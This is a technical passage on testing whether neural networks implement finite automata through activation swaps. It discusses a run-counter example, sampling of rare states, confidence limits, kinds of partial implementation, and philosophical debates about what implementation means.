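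A neural network has no useful limit of this kind. A recurrent network with 64 hidden units, each stored as a 32-bit number, could in principle have 2^2048 different hidden vectors. A transformer can keep separate activations for every earlier position, so the information it carries grows with the input's length. A test suite that allowed for so many states would be far too large to run.

A complete suite would test only whether outputs are right on ordinary inputs, so a network that recounts the last three symbols could pass without carrying a state forward. Swaps test the internal state, but a swapped run combines activity from two inputs, and the theorem covers only a device that starts in its initial state and reads a string. Passing every swap test therefore does not imply that untested swaps will work.

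Coverage is still a useful checklist. In the transition table test, the source prefix corresponds to a string in the state cover, x selects the transition, and the identifying continuation distinguishes the possible results. The run counter has eight transitions, and each can be tested with three base states other than its source state, so full coverage needs at least 24 kinds of swap, each with several different prefixes.

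### When later positions reread the input

In a transformer, the state can be present at every position without passing from one position to the next. A position that attends to earlier ones receives their activity from the layer below, so activity that first appears after the last attention layer cannot affect later positions.

The run counter is especially vulnerable to this because the last three symbols determine its state. For example, a transformer could have two attention layers. The first reads the current and previous symbols and records whether the current run of a's has length 0, 1, or at least 2. The second outputs the state, which is the previous position's record plus one if the current symbol is a, and 0 if it is b. This network solves the task for strings of any length and holds the complete state after layer 2, but the next position reads only the coarser record from layer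 1.

Suppose the experimenter copies the whole vector at the last position of the source bbaa into the last position of the base bbb, and then adds the continuation aa:

| Run | At the swap | After a | After aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton's prediction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| No swap | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap after layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap after layer 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The swap after layer 2 gives the right output immediately and has no effect afterwards. That site would score 1 in every cell of the pair matrix but look idle in the transition table. The swap after layer 1 has the opposite pattern. It would pass all eight cells of the transition table, although the site does not distinguish states 2 and 3 and its effect disappears after one more symbol. The layer 1 site fails if the test also requires the right output at the swap or includes the continuation aa. By the third added symbol, the copied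 state no longer matters, so neither site can be tested.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* explains that if each update needs the previous position's state from a lower layer, a transformer needs another attention layer for every further update. Its two-layer transformers had to count up to 20 items, so they could not carry the count forward one item at a time. To check this, the experimenters replaced the entire vector after the first layer at the latest position. The networks continued as in the base run in 96.4% of cases, and in 94.9% when they had trained on a version in which position did not reveal the count. These swaps are stronger evidence than a low DAS score, because a DAS search can miss the relevant part of the vector, and the swaps replaced all of it.

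More layers do not guarantee that a transformer carries a state either. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* describes a way to track permutations without carrying one, in which each layer combines neighbouring groups of inputs into larger ones. Eight permutations become four products, then two, then one, so three layers are enough where one update per layer would need about eight. The products describe how to get from an initial state to a final state, and each position can compute its own answer from them. Swapping the product at one position then affects only the later positions that use it.

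An experimenter can test which route a network uses by removing the activity at some earlier positions and checking whether the answer is still correct. Shan and colleagues did this after their models had written out a list of the records. Setting the activity for the original records to zero left accuracy at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while doing the same to the written list reduced it to 1% and 15%. The final count therefore came from the list, not from rereading the original text. For the run counter, the equivalent test would block positions after the swap from attending to any of the base prefix except the swapped position. If the network still made correct transitions, it would be getting the state from the swapped position. A failure would be harder to interpret, since blocking attention can also disrupt a network in other ways.

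### Networks that write out the state

A language model that reasons in writing can use its own text to carry the state forward. Zhang and colleagues had 60 possible written states and 60 symbols, which gave 3,600 combinations. Each state is reached by 60 of them. For each neuron in the late feedforward layers, they found the 60 combinations for which the neuron contributed most to the correct next state. They compared these with the 60 combinations that lead to each state, and assigned the neuron to the state with the most overlap if that overlap was well above chance.

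This method assigned 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, compared with 79.6% and 38.7% in the two layers before it. The match was perfect for 15.5% of the last layer's neurons. The result resembles a transition table, but like the compression and distinction scores, it is only a correlation.

At each step, 79.7% of the most active neurons belonged to the group for the correct next state (the precision), but they made up only 25.3% of that group (the recall). The cutoff for "most active" may explain much of the low recall, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean that the network uses different neurons at different steps. Dividing precision by recall suggests that the groups were about three times as large as the set of neurons counted as active. If so, recall could not have exceeded about 32% even with perfect precision.

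Their test with a false last state is closer to a swap. It cut accuracy to 0.017, while errors in earlier written states made almost no difference. Both results would be expected from a network that implements the automaton, because the correct move from a false state usually leads to a different state than the correct move from the true one. But a network that guessed at random among 60 states would also be right about 1.7% of the time. Checking how often the network moved to the successor of the false state would distinguish these explanations.

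Training with false states raised the accuracy to 0.896, apparently because the network learned to recover the true state from activity at the previous position. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the last layer's attention to that position, a probe's score for the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to almost zero. The same block had little effect on a network trained without false states. A network that corrects errors this way might also use its backup copy of the state to undo a swap, and so fail the transition test.

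To test what models write after a swap, Shan and colleagues had them list the records without numbering them, and copied activity from the end of one item into the end of the item before it. If the activity carried the model's place in the list, the model should skip one record. It did so in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma, compared with 0 and 2 when the copied activity came from the same item. When the model skipped correctly, the next item was also right in 24 of 24 trials for Qwen and 20 of 21 for Gemma, so most failures happened at the first step. Success at the second step is weaker evidence that the copied state persisted, because by then the model had written the name of the new record and could look up what came next. The copied activity also contained information about the record itself, so the model may have continued from that record without using a count.

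Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, tried to test the same action from different states. Their prompts describe moves through a randomly generated automaton, and the model has to name the next state. States are in lower case and actions in capitals. In one example, the normal prompt is `a A b B c A d B a A`, and the answer is `b` because action `A` led from `a` to `b` at the start. The altered prompt replaces `c` with `a`. They copied activity from the normal run into the altered run and measured how much this restored the model's preference for the original answer.

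In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1B, neither information about the changed state nor information about the action reliably reached the last token. When the prompts contained a long series of actions that left the state unchanged, state information reached the last token at around layer 24 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 in Pythia-1B. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match patterns and do not combine state and action.

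However, the example does not cleanly test a transition. In the altered prompt, action A leads from a first to b and then to d, which no deterministic automaton allows. Both prompts also end with the same state and action, so the change affects the evidence about the rule but not the current state. A transition test would keep the described moves consistent and vary only the state before the final action. With the normal prompt's moves as context, a prompt ending in "a A" should give b, and one ending in "c A" should give d. The test should also use only transitions that the prompt has already shown, since a model cannot work out the others in a randomly generated automaton.

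## States and transitions that rarely occur

Testing every transition of the run counter from every other base state takes at least 24 kinds of swap, and ordinary inputs supply them very unevenly. One natural pair in 125 has its source in state 3, so an experimenter who wants 30 such pairs needs about 3,750 draws on average. Asking for a particular base state or next symbol as well multiplies the cost:

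| Required swap | Frequency | Average draws for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Source state 3 | 1 in 125 | 3,750 |
| Source state 3, then a | 1 in 625 | 18,750 |
| Base state 2, source state 3 | 1 in 3,906 | 117,000 |
| Base state 2, source state 3, then a | 1 in 19,531 | 586,000 |

The draws take very little compute if the experimenter can generate strings and discard the unwanted ones before running the network. But a fixed collection of text may not contain 30 examples. Natural draws also fill the column for state 3 unevenly. Of the 30 pairs, about 24 will have base state 0, five base state 1, and one base state 2.

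### What thirty successes rule out

If a cell's true failure rate is f, then n independent swaps all succeed with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a network passes all 30 swaps in a cell, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate there is 9.5%. A network that fails 9.1% of the time still has a 6% chance of passing all 30. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 swaps without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A single failure among 30 raises the limit to about 15%. These figures apply to one cell at a time. If all 16 limits must hold at once, a standard correction divides the 5% allowance for error among the cells, and 30 swaps without a failure in each cell then rule out only failure rates above 17.5%.

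Small samples are much better at detecting a cell that always fails. Five failures out of five put the success rate below about 45%. So it makes sense to run a few swaps in every cell first and save the large samples for rare cells that seem to work.

The formula assumes that swaps are independent, which is hard to achieve for rare states. Only four prefixes of length 5 end in state 3, so 30 swaps from such prefixes copy in at most four different sets of activity. If success depends entirely on the source prefix, the experimenter has run four tests instead of 30, and a failure rate as high as 53% is still plausible even if every swap succeeds. At length 8 there are 32 such prefixes, enough to use a different one for each of the 30 swaps.

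### A fixed number of swaps per cell

The experimenter can draw state pairs directly with the prefix sampler described earlier, giving each of the 16 cells 30 swaps, for a total of 480. Weighting each cell's success rate by the cell's natural frequency then recovers the natural score, provided the prefixes within each cell also occur at their natural frequencies. Suppose all 30 swaps succeed in every cell except the three that copy state 3 into another base state, where 15 of 30 succeed. The unweighted average is 435/480, or 0.906. Those three cells have a combined natural weight of 0.0079, so the natural score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.0079, or 0.996.

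The recovered score is less precise than one would expect from 480 swaps, because nearly all the weight falls on a few cells. If the success rate is about the same in every cell, the score's variance is proportional to Σ w²/m, where w is a cell's natural weight and m is the number of swaps in it. Here Σ w² is 0.444, so the swaps estimate the natural score only as precisely as 67 natural pairs would.

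An uneven allocation mostly fixes this. With 1,000 swaps, the experimenter can put 30 in each of the 13 rarest cells, 436 in the cell that pairs state 0 with itself, and 87 in each of the two cells that pair states 0 and 1. The natural score is then as precise as one from about 720 natural pairs, compared with 141 if the swaps were divided equally among the cells.

### Rare states and unusual prefixes

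A low score in the cells for state 3 may be due to the prefixes that reach it. An ordinary ten-symbol prefix contains two a's on average. Ten-symbol prefixes that end in state 3 contain an average of 4.4 when drawn from the ordinary input distribution and 6.5 when all such prefixes are equally likely. When they are equally likely, half of them end in a run of at least four a's. A network that handles state 3 well might fail on these prefixes if its training inputs rarely contained so many a's.

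Drawing the prefixes with their natural symbol probabilities removes the avoidable part of this difference. The three final a's must remain because every prefix that reaches state 3 ends in aaa, but prefixes that end in aaab can serve as a control, since they contain the same rare run and end in state 0. If swaps from these control prefixes also fail, the run itself is probably the cause. If they succeed while swaps from prefixes ending in aaa fail, state 3 is the better explanation.

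An unusual history can cause errors even when no state is rare. A *flip-flop* is an automaton that stores one bit. A write instruction sets the bit, while read and ignore instructions leave it unchanged. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of 256 instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After a read, the network had to give the bit that followed the latest write. The stored bit was 0 as often as it was 1.

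In the training sequences, 80% of the instructions were to ignore, 10% to write and 10% to read. Liu and colleagues then tested the networks on sparse sequences, in which 98% of the instructions were to ignore, and on dense ones, in which 10% were. Both contain histories that were rare in training. The chance that 100 consecutive instructions include no write is about one in 38,000 in training and 37% in the sparse sequences, where 1% of the instructions are writes. The chance that ten consecutive instructions include no ignore is one in ten million in training and 35% in the dense sequences.

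The transformers could appear perfect on new sequences like those in training, yet they made scattered errors on both tests. Their error rates varied between training runs and even between stages of the same run. A one-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, answered every read correctly in all 100 runs after training on a twentieth as many samples. Liu and colleagues reduced the transformers' errors about tenfold with training penalties that made attention concentrate on fewer positions, but did not eliminate them.

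Forgetting distant symbols cannot be the full explanation, since a network that retained only recent symbols would have no trouble with dense sequences. Liu and colleagues point to two weaknesses of attention: it can spread too thinly over a long sequence, and it can concentrate on the wrong position. These results concern ordinary accuracy, not swaps, but they show a limit of the pair matrix. Both states would look common and well tested in the matrix, so to find the errors the experimenter would have to subdivide each cell according to the distance to the latest write.

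In later work, Allchin trained networks to report an automaton's state on sequences of up to 32 symbols. On sequences of up to 128, a recurrent network was always right, while a transformer trained to track whether the number of ones was even or odd scored 0.54, about the same as guessing. *mGRADE* (2025) proposes an architecture that combines recurrent gating with convolutions. It contains proofs about predicting flip-flop languages, where prediction requires that a linear classifier recover the valid next symbols from the model's output with 100% accuracy. Such proofs concern what an architecture can represent. Liu and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can also represent the flip-flop perfectly, but the transformers they trained still made errors.

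### When the network is wrong without a swap

A network is trained on fewer examples of rare states, so it may give wrong answers there even on ordinary inputs. A failed swap is then weak evidence about the site. To distinguish such errors from a problem with the site, the experimenter can use the same check as for transitions, a reference run on the source prefix followed by the base continuation, with nothing copied. The experimenter can then judge the swap against either the automaton's prediction or the network's output in the reference run.

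The table applies both to swaps that copy state 3 into bases 0, 1 and 2, with the state readout and an empty continuation:

| Network | Reference run correct | Swap matches automaton | Swap matches reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count stops at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right on half of state 3 prefixes, site carries the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| State 3 in a separate flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two networks, the site transfers whatever the network has computed, but the computation is wrong. In the third, the network computes state 3 correctly but stores it elsewhere. The score against the automaton cannot distinguish the first network from the third.

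Agreement with the reference run does not by itself support the automaton, since the runs always agree when the site is a recurrent network's entire hidden vector. But agreement can show that a different automaton would fit better. Wu and colleagues note that IIA can reach 100% even for a network that makes mistakes, if the hypothesized algorithm makes the same ones. The network whose count stops at 2 would score 100% against a three-state counter.

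### Keeping only inputs that the network answers correctly

Many experimenters exclude inputs that the network answers wrongly, reasoning that the hypothesis explains how the network succeeds. If errors concentrate in rare states, this filter removes those states from the score. For the network whose count stops at 2, the filter discards every prefix in state 3. This removes only 1.6% of natural pairs but raises the score from 0.992 to 1, so the network appears to implement the complete automaton.

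Partial filtering is harder to notice. If a network answers correctly on 10% of the prefixes in state 3, three out of 30 pass the filter, and collecting 30 that pass takes about 37,500 natural draws. The prefixes that pass may also share some feature that makes them easy for the network. Reporting how many prefixes the filter removes from each state shows the problem and takes no extra work.

A comparison from 2023 shows how scores can differ between correct and incorrect inputs. Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it to say yes if a price fell between two bounds and no otherwise, with amounts from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. Their hypothesis had two true-or-false variables, one for whether the price was above the lower bound and one for whether it was below the upper bound. They searched several layers and text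 positions and reported the highest IIA:

| Inputs | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation with main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Answered correctly | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Answered wrongly | 0 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The last column compares the pattern of scores across layers and positions with that in the main experiment. The pattern for wrong answers was similar, so Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca used the same mechanism for them and narrowly missed the right output.

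The 0.71 should be compared with a different baseline, because an idle site scores 1 − u instead of u when the base answer is wrong and only two answers are possible. Leaving the wrong answer unchanged then fails every uninformative pair and passes every active one. In this experiment the difference is probably small. Swaps along random directions scored about 0.5 on all inputs, which suggests that about half of the pairs were active, so 0.71 is well above an idle site's score. For the alarm readout with natural pairs, however, the baseline would change from 0.984 to 0.016.

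Before drawing any pairs, Wu and colleagues also limited the task to price ranges whose two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider ones. The scores therefore don't cover those ranges. For an automaton, the equivalent would be to use only prefixes that lead to states the network handles well.

### Rare carries in binary addition

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), tested a carry variable that is extremely unbalanced under ordinary inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to add 1 to a binary number, writing the highest bit first, and compared them with a logical program. For each bit of the answer, the program copies the corresponding input bit, computes the carry into that position, and flips the bit if the carry is 1. The carry is 1 only if all lower bits are 1. The program is not a finite automaton,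 and any automaton for this task with the highest bit first needs a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of bits.

If all 8-bit numbers are equally likely, the carry into the top bit is 1 for one number in 128. Base and source have the same carry in 98.4% of natural pairs, since (127/128)² + (1/128)² = 0.984. An idle site passes all of these pairs. Its average score over the bit positions would be 0.84 for 8-bit numbers and 0.92 for 16-bit numbers. The study's IIA of 0.96 for the carry at 16 bits would therefore be weak evidence if it came from natural pairs.

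The imbalance does not inflate the score of 0.96, because Lu and colleagues used only pairs in which the carry differed between base and source. At each position, they drew these pairs uniformly, trained a separate DAS rotation on 2,000 of them and scored it on 1,000 others. Swapping the carry in any such pair should flip the output bit, so a site that has no effect on the output scores 0 in an accurate network.

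This also changes how to read the lower scores from Lu and colleagues, who treat 0.5 as chance. That baseline fits an untrained network, because its answers match a random bit half the time. But their trained network answered all test inputs correctly, so a carry score of 0.53 after the first attention layer suggests that swaps there flipped about half of the output bits. Swaps at a site with no effect on the output would have flipped none.

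Balancing the pairs cannot create more inputs with the rare value. At any bit length, only two numbers produce a carry into the top bit: the one with all ones and the one with a zero followed by ones. Each pair for the top position must include one of them. For 8-bit numbers, this allows 2 × 254 × 2 = 1,016 ordered pairs, so 2,000 training pairs and 1,000 scoring pairs must contain repeats. The score at that position shows whether the alignment works for two particular inputs, but is little evidence of whether it would work for an unfamiliar one.

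For the longest numbers, 20 and 24 bits, Lu and colleagues sampled 50,000 inputs and used half for training and half for testing. The expected number of sampled inputs that produce a carry into the top bit is 0.1 at 20 bits and 0.006 at 24 bits. The expected number is also below one for each of the top four positions at 20 bits and each of the top eight at 24 bits. The average can include all these positions only if some pairs came from outside the sample.

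Perfect test accuracy is also weaker evidence at these lengths. Suppose a 24-bit network failed on every number that ends in at least 16 ones. A test set of 25,000 random numbers would contain none of them about two times in three, and the network would then score 100%.

The reported IIA for the carry falls from 0.98 at 8 bits to 0.95 at 24. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer chains of bits, and say that their scores by position confirm the trend. The averages alone don't rule out large failures at individual positions. At 16 bits, an average of 0.96 could come from perfect scores at 15 positions and 0.36 at the top one. At 24 bits, the average could still be 0.958 if one position failed completely.

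The lowest bit is an extreme case because the carry into it is always 1. No two inputs differ in that carry, so no swap can test whether the network would respond correctly to a carry of 0.

### States that the inputs never visit

Values and states that never occur matter under some definitions of implementing an automaton but not others. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. For example, suppose an automaton without inputs alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so one can label its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and those during the second, fourth and sixth minutes B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA.

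Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that this reproduces only a *trace*, the states the automaton passes through on one run. He requires a mapping from physical states to automaton states that covers every entry in the transition table, including entries that never come up. If the system were in a physical state that maps to q and received an input that maps to x, it would have to move to a state that maps to δ(q, x) and give the right output. For example, if an automaton alternates between A and B but also has a rule that leads from C to D, a system without that rule would implement only part of the automaton.

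For the run counter, suppose the inputs of interest never contain three a's in a row. A network with only states 0, 1 and 2 answers all these inputs correctly and can pass every swap between their prefixes. By Chalmers's standard, it does not implement the run counter, because it would go wrong after reading a in state 2.

Someone who wants to explain the network's behaviour on those inputs may not care, and the theory of causal abstraction allows this choice because it does not specify a distribution over interventions. A claim about the restricted inputs can be accurate, but it cannot distinguish the four-state counter from a three-state one.

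In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a narrower version of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. Even if that is right, a trace is not enough to predict what happens after a swap. A swap tests what the network would do if it were in a state that the base prefix did not produce, which is the kind of conditional that Chalmers requires.

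Those conditionals are still not enough to make implementation demanding. Chalmers shows that a system satisfies them if it has the right input and output behaviour, keeps a complete record of its inputs, and contains a dial that stays at whatever value it is set to. The construction has three steps:

1. Set the dial to 1 and assign each possible input record to the state that the automaton reaches after reading those inputs.
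2. If some state has no record, set the dial to 2, let the empty record stand for that state, and assign the longer records from there.
3. Continue with new dial settings until every state has at least one record.

Each record determines the next one when a symbol arrives, so every transition is correct, even though the automaton's structure comes entirely from the mapping. A transformer's activity at earlier positions can serve as such a record, so a flexible enough alignment can find an automaton in almost any network. Chalmers responds by dividing the state into components and requiring a separate physical part for each, with the right dependencies between the parts. For example, a run counter that stores its state as two binary digits would need two sites and a transition rule for each. This requirement is stricter than allowing a single site with an unrestricted map.

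#### One added input

Restricting the inputs is also a problem because a description that is correct on all of them can fail on a single new one. On strings of a's and b's, the run counter's state equals the number of symbols since the last b or the start of the string, up to three. A network that counts symbols and one that counts a's behave identically on these strings, so swaps cannot reveal which quantity the site holds.

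If we add a symbol c that should leave the state unchanged, the automaton is in state 2 after baca, but the network that counts symbols outputs 3. Although the earlier tests were accurate, they supported an account of the mechanism that fails on the first string with a c.

As with the test suites for automata, no finite set of tests can prevent this, so if the argument counted against swaps, it would count against every empirical method. It is more useful to state the condition under which the description holds, which here is that the input contains only a's and b's. The experimenter can then look for inputs that separate quantities that happen to coincide.

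#### Unvisited and unreachable states

The condition also matters when the network helps to choose its own inputs. Allchin's agents picked some of the symbols that drove their automata, which affected the states that came up. On the agents' own runs, 106 of 153 automata fell below the threshold for recovering the state with a probe. When Allchin tested the same networks on random symbols, ten more fell below the threshold, because the agents' behaviour had made the original test too easy, and four rose above it. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the main difference was how often each state appeared rather than which ones appeared.

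Unlike a rare state, a state that no input reaches has no source runs to supply its activity. Suppose someone adds a state 4 to the run counter, with transitions out of it but none into it. No prefix ends in state 4, so 9 of the 25 cells in the new pair matrix stay empty. The experimenter could write an invented vector into the site, but nothing in the network's ordinary runs would justify calling that vector state 4. The automaton's outputs never depend on this state, so no ordinary test could reveal that the network lacks it.

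States that are unreachable from the start state are common in automata that nobody has simplified. Allchin generated the 153 automata at random, and 26 of them contained unreachable states, which never entered the probe's training or scoring. The experimenter can find these states before the test by following the transitions from the start state. In an automaton with n states, every reachable state can be reached by a prefix of at most n − 1 symbols, so the experimenter can delete any state that no such prefix reaches. A reachable state that the chosen inputs miss should stay in the pair matrix, with its cells marked as untested.

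## What a score between chance and one can mean

Pîslar and colleagues ask, about algorithms that describe a network only partly, whether a hypothesis is mostly right or could be completely misleading when 70% of swaps succeed. For an automaton, the answer depends first on how the input pairs are chosen. On the run counter with the state readout and no continuation, an idle site scores 0.667 with natural-frequency pairs and 0.25 with uniform state pairs. A score of 0.70 is therefore barely above the idle site's in the first case (0.10 after rescaling) and well above it in the second (0.60). But even a score well above the idle site's can come from networks that have learned quite different things.

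An older approach avoided partial scores by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical formulas with two truth values joined by "and" or "or" and up to three negations, which gives 64 possible inputs. For several hypotheses about one intermediate variable, at least 80% of swaps among all 64 inputs succeeded, but the sets they found on which every swap succeeded contained at most half of the inputs.

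Half of the inputs supply only a quarter of the pairs, since both base and source must belong to the set. Even if all of those pairs succeed, the remaining pairs must succeed at least 73% of the time to reach 80% overall. The failures therefore don't come from a separate group of inputs on which the hypothesis is simply false. Some of the successes may also be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a formula has only two possible values and many swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

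### Five kinds of partial implementation

A network can fail to fully implement an automaton in at least five ways. It may lack some states, or merge several states and so run a smaller automaton. It may implement the automaton for only some inputs. All its swaps may be equally unreliable. Or it may store every state correctly but make a wrong transition from one of them. The table gives an example of each for the run counter with the state readout. The first two scores use the empty continuation, and the last row leaves out prefixes that end in more than three a's because that network is already wrong after them.

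| Fault | Example | Natural pairs | Uniform pairs | Uniform pairs, continuation a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | The count stops at 2 | 0.992 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Merged states | The network treats all nonzero states as state 1 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Some inputs only | The output follows the base whenever the base is in state 0 | 0.84 | 0.8125 | 1 |
| Noise | Every swap succeeds with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
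| Wrong transition | A fourth a returns the count to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The third network outputs 0 whenever the latest symbol is b. Its fault affects the most common base state, yet its natural score is slightly higher than its uniform score because most of the natural pairs with base state 0 also have source state 0, and those swaps succeed anyway.

The score 0.75 appears in three rows, for three different reasons. Two of those networks can also match on both of their main scores. With the continuation a, the network with the wrong transition scores 0.992 on natural pairs and 0.75 on uniform pairs, and the network with the missing state gets the same scores with the empty continuation.

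A score of 0.96 can be the most misleading. The second network registers only whether the latest symbol was an a, so it keeps no count. A researcher who saw only the natural score would probably conclude that it counts.

### Measurements that separate the five

A wrong transition is the easiest fault to recognize, because swaps succeed immediately and fail only after the network has read more symbols. For the first two networks, the score also falls when the continuation is `a`, but it starts below 1, and for the third network it rises to 1.

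To check for merged states, the experimenter can score the network against the smaller automaton in which those states are merged. The second network passes every swap against an automaton with two states, 0 and "not 0", and the first passes every swap against a three-state counter. So on the run counter, losing state 3 can be the same as merging it with state 2. The two faults differ if the network has no consistent response to the missing state. If its responses after aaa were scattered over several states, no three-state automaton would predict them.

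Merging an automaton's states produces another automaton only if each symbol takes all the states in a group to the same group. Suppose someone merges states 1 and 3 of the run counter but keeps state 2 separate. Reading an a in the merged state could then lead either to state 2 or back to the merged state. Geiger and colleagues call the general operation a *value merge* and give an example in which it fails. A variable X is 0 or 1, and a second variable Y equals X + 2. If someone merges the two values of X, nothing in the new model determines whether Y is 2 or 3.

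Of the 15 ways to group four states, only four meet this condition for the run counter, and they correspond to counters that stop at 3, 2, 1 and 0. A network that consistently merges states 1 and 3 is therefore not running a smaller version of the run counter, even if its score is high.

When a merger works, the smaller automaton may be the better explanation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that the crimson caused the peck, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, if a network responds the same way to states 1, 2 and 3, it is misleading to explain its output by saying that it was in state 2.

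The third and fourth faults are harder to tell apart. A trained network normally gives the same result every time the experimenter repeats a swap, so "noise" here means that success depends on something the experimenter has not identified. Suppose a network tracks the state correctly for prefixes of up to 19 symbols and fails on all longer ones. If source lengths are spread evenly from 5 to 24, a quarter of the swaps fail, regardless of the states involved. Every cell of the pair matrix is then 0.75, just as for the noisy network. Grouping the swaps by source length gives a score of 1 for lengths up to 19 and 0 for longer ones.

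The experimenter can look for such a hidden cause without guessing what it is, for example by pairing each source prefix with 100 different bases and comparing the success rates. If every swap succeeds independently with probability 0.75, these rates have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so most lie between 0.66 and 0.84. A much wider spread means that some property of the source prefix matters. The same comparison for base prefixes can reveal a cause in the base prefix. A narrow spread in both comparisons is evidence for noise, although success could still depend on the particular combination of base and source.

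*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises a related concern about the inputs used to find a site. A network may store the hypothesized variable there only for a narrow range of inputs, in which case even a score of 1 on those inputs would not rule out the third fault.

### Swaps that leave parity behind

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* gives a real example of a middling score with a simple cause. The researchers trained language models to read up to 100 permutations of three or five objects and give the combined permutation after each one. Some models learned the *associative algorithm*, which groups neighbouring permutations layer by layer. Others learned a *parity-associative algorithm*. They first compute whether the combined permutation is even or odd, which they can do in a few early layers, then find the rest by the associative method. Models that differed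 only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms.

To tell the two apart, the researchers used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. At one layer, they copied the source's activity into the base run at every position up to a chosen point, then measured how far the output moved towards the source's answer. Each algorithm predicts a characteristic pattern, or *signature*:

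- In the associative algorithm, later positions gradually absorb the information from earlier ones. The deeper the layer, the more positions the experimenter has to copy to change the answer, and this number grows exponentially with depth.
- In the parity-associative algorithm, the same pattern appears if both sequences end in the same parity. If they end in opposite parities, the deeper layers give the source's full answer only when the experimenter copies the entire sequence, because the last position already has the base's parity.

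For the parity-associative algorithm, averaging the two kinds of pairs gives a region where the output moves about 50% of the way. The researchers found this region in some of their models. When they plotted the two kinds of pairs separately, the patterns differed sharply in those models but were the same in the associative ones. The wrong-parity answers mentioned earlier came from swaps in the 50% region.

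If a swap transfers everything except parity, the network combines the base's parity with the rest of the source's state, so its answer is right exactly when the two parities agree. Half of all permutations are even, so this happens for half of state pairs drawn uniformly, and the IIA is 0.5. Scoring the matching and differing pairs separately gives 1 when the parities agree and 0 when they differ, whereas a noisy site would score about 0.5 on both groups. The average also depends on how the pairs are chosen. Three objects have six states, and each state shares its parity with two of the other five, so the IIA would be 0.4 if the two states in each pair had to differ.

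The experiments compared the log-probabilities of the source's answer and the base's answer instead of measuring IIA. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant a full move to the source's answer. A network that combines the source's information with the base's parity may give a third answer and leave the source's and base's answers about equally likely. That single swap could score about 0.5, but IIA would count it as a failure. The 50% region may therefore include many partial effects as well as a mixture of complete successes and complete failures.

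The researchers say that a model must show the signature if it uses the algorithm, but that the signature alone does not prove it does. As further evidence, they found that a linear probe could read the parity from early layers of the parity-associative models, and that the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full answer did. For three objects, one attention head in such a model gave significantly more attention to odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3% for any head in an associative model.

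### Average and worst case

IIA averages over swaps, but a researcher may care more about the worst result. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines several ways to measure how far a simple causal model is from a detailed one. The strictest is the largest disagreement between the two models over all permitted interventions and all background conditions. For swaps that either succeed or fail, this gives a score of 0 if any swap fails.

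A less strict version averages over the background conditions but still takes the worst intervention. For an automaton, the intervention sets the state to q, and the background condition is the base input. In terms of the pair matrix M, the score is

worst-source score = min over q of Σ p_b M(b, q)

where the sum runs over base states b and p_b is the frequency of each. For the network that follows the base in state 0, copying in state 1, 2 or 3 succeeds only from the other base states, which have a combined frequency of 0.2.

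| Network | Average over natural pairs | Worst source state | Worst single swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count stops at 2 | 0.992 | 0 | 0 |
| All nonzero states treated as 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the base in state 0 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Every swap succeeds with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Ranking the networks by their worst source state instead of their average moves the noisy network from last place to first, and the network whose count stops at 2 from first to joint last. The average is more useful to someone who wants to predict an ordinary swap, and the worst source state to someone who wants to be able to set the network to any state they choose.

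The last column can't distinguish these networks. Its values are also hard to estimate, because the measured worst case can only stay the same or get worse as the experimenter tests more swaps.

Beckers and colleagues give a reason not to take the worst case over every detail. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not usually consider that one corner could be extremely hot and the rest frozen, with an average of 70°F. The paper therefore allows a probability distribution over the detailed ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For the run counter, many prefixes can supply the activity for state 3. The experimenter can average over these prefixes in proportion to how often they occur, so that an unusual prefix has little effect on the score, and still report the worst source state, even if that state is rare.

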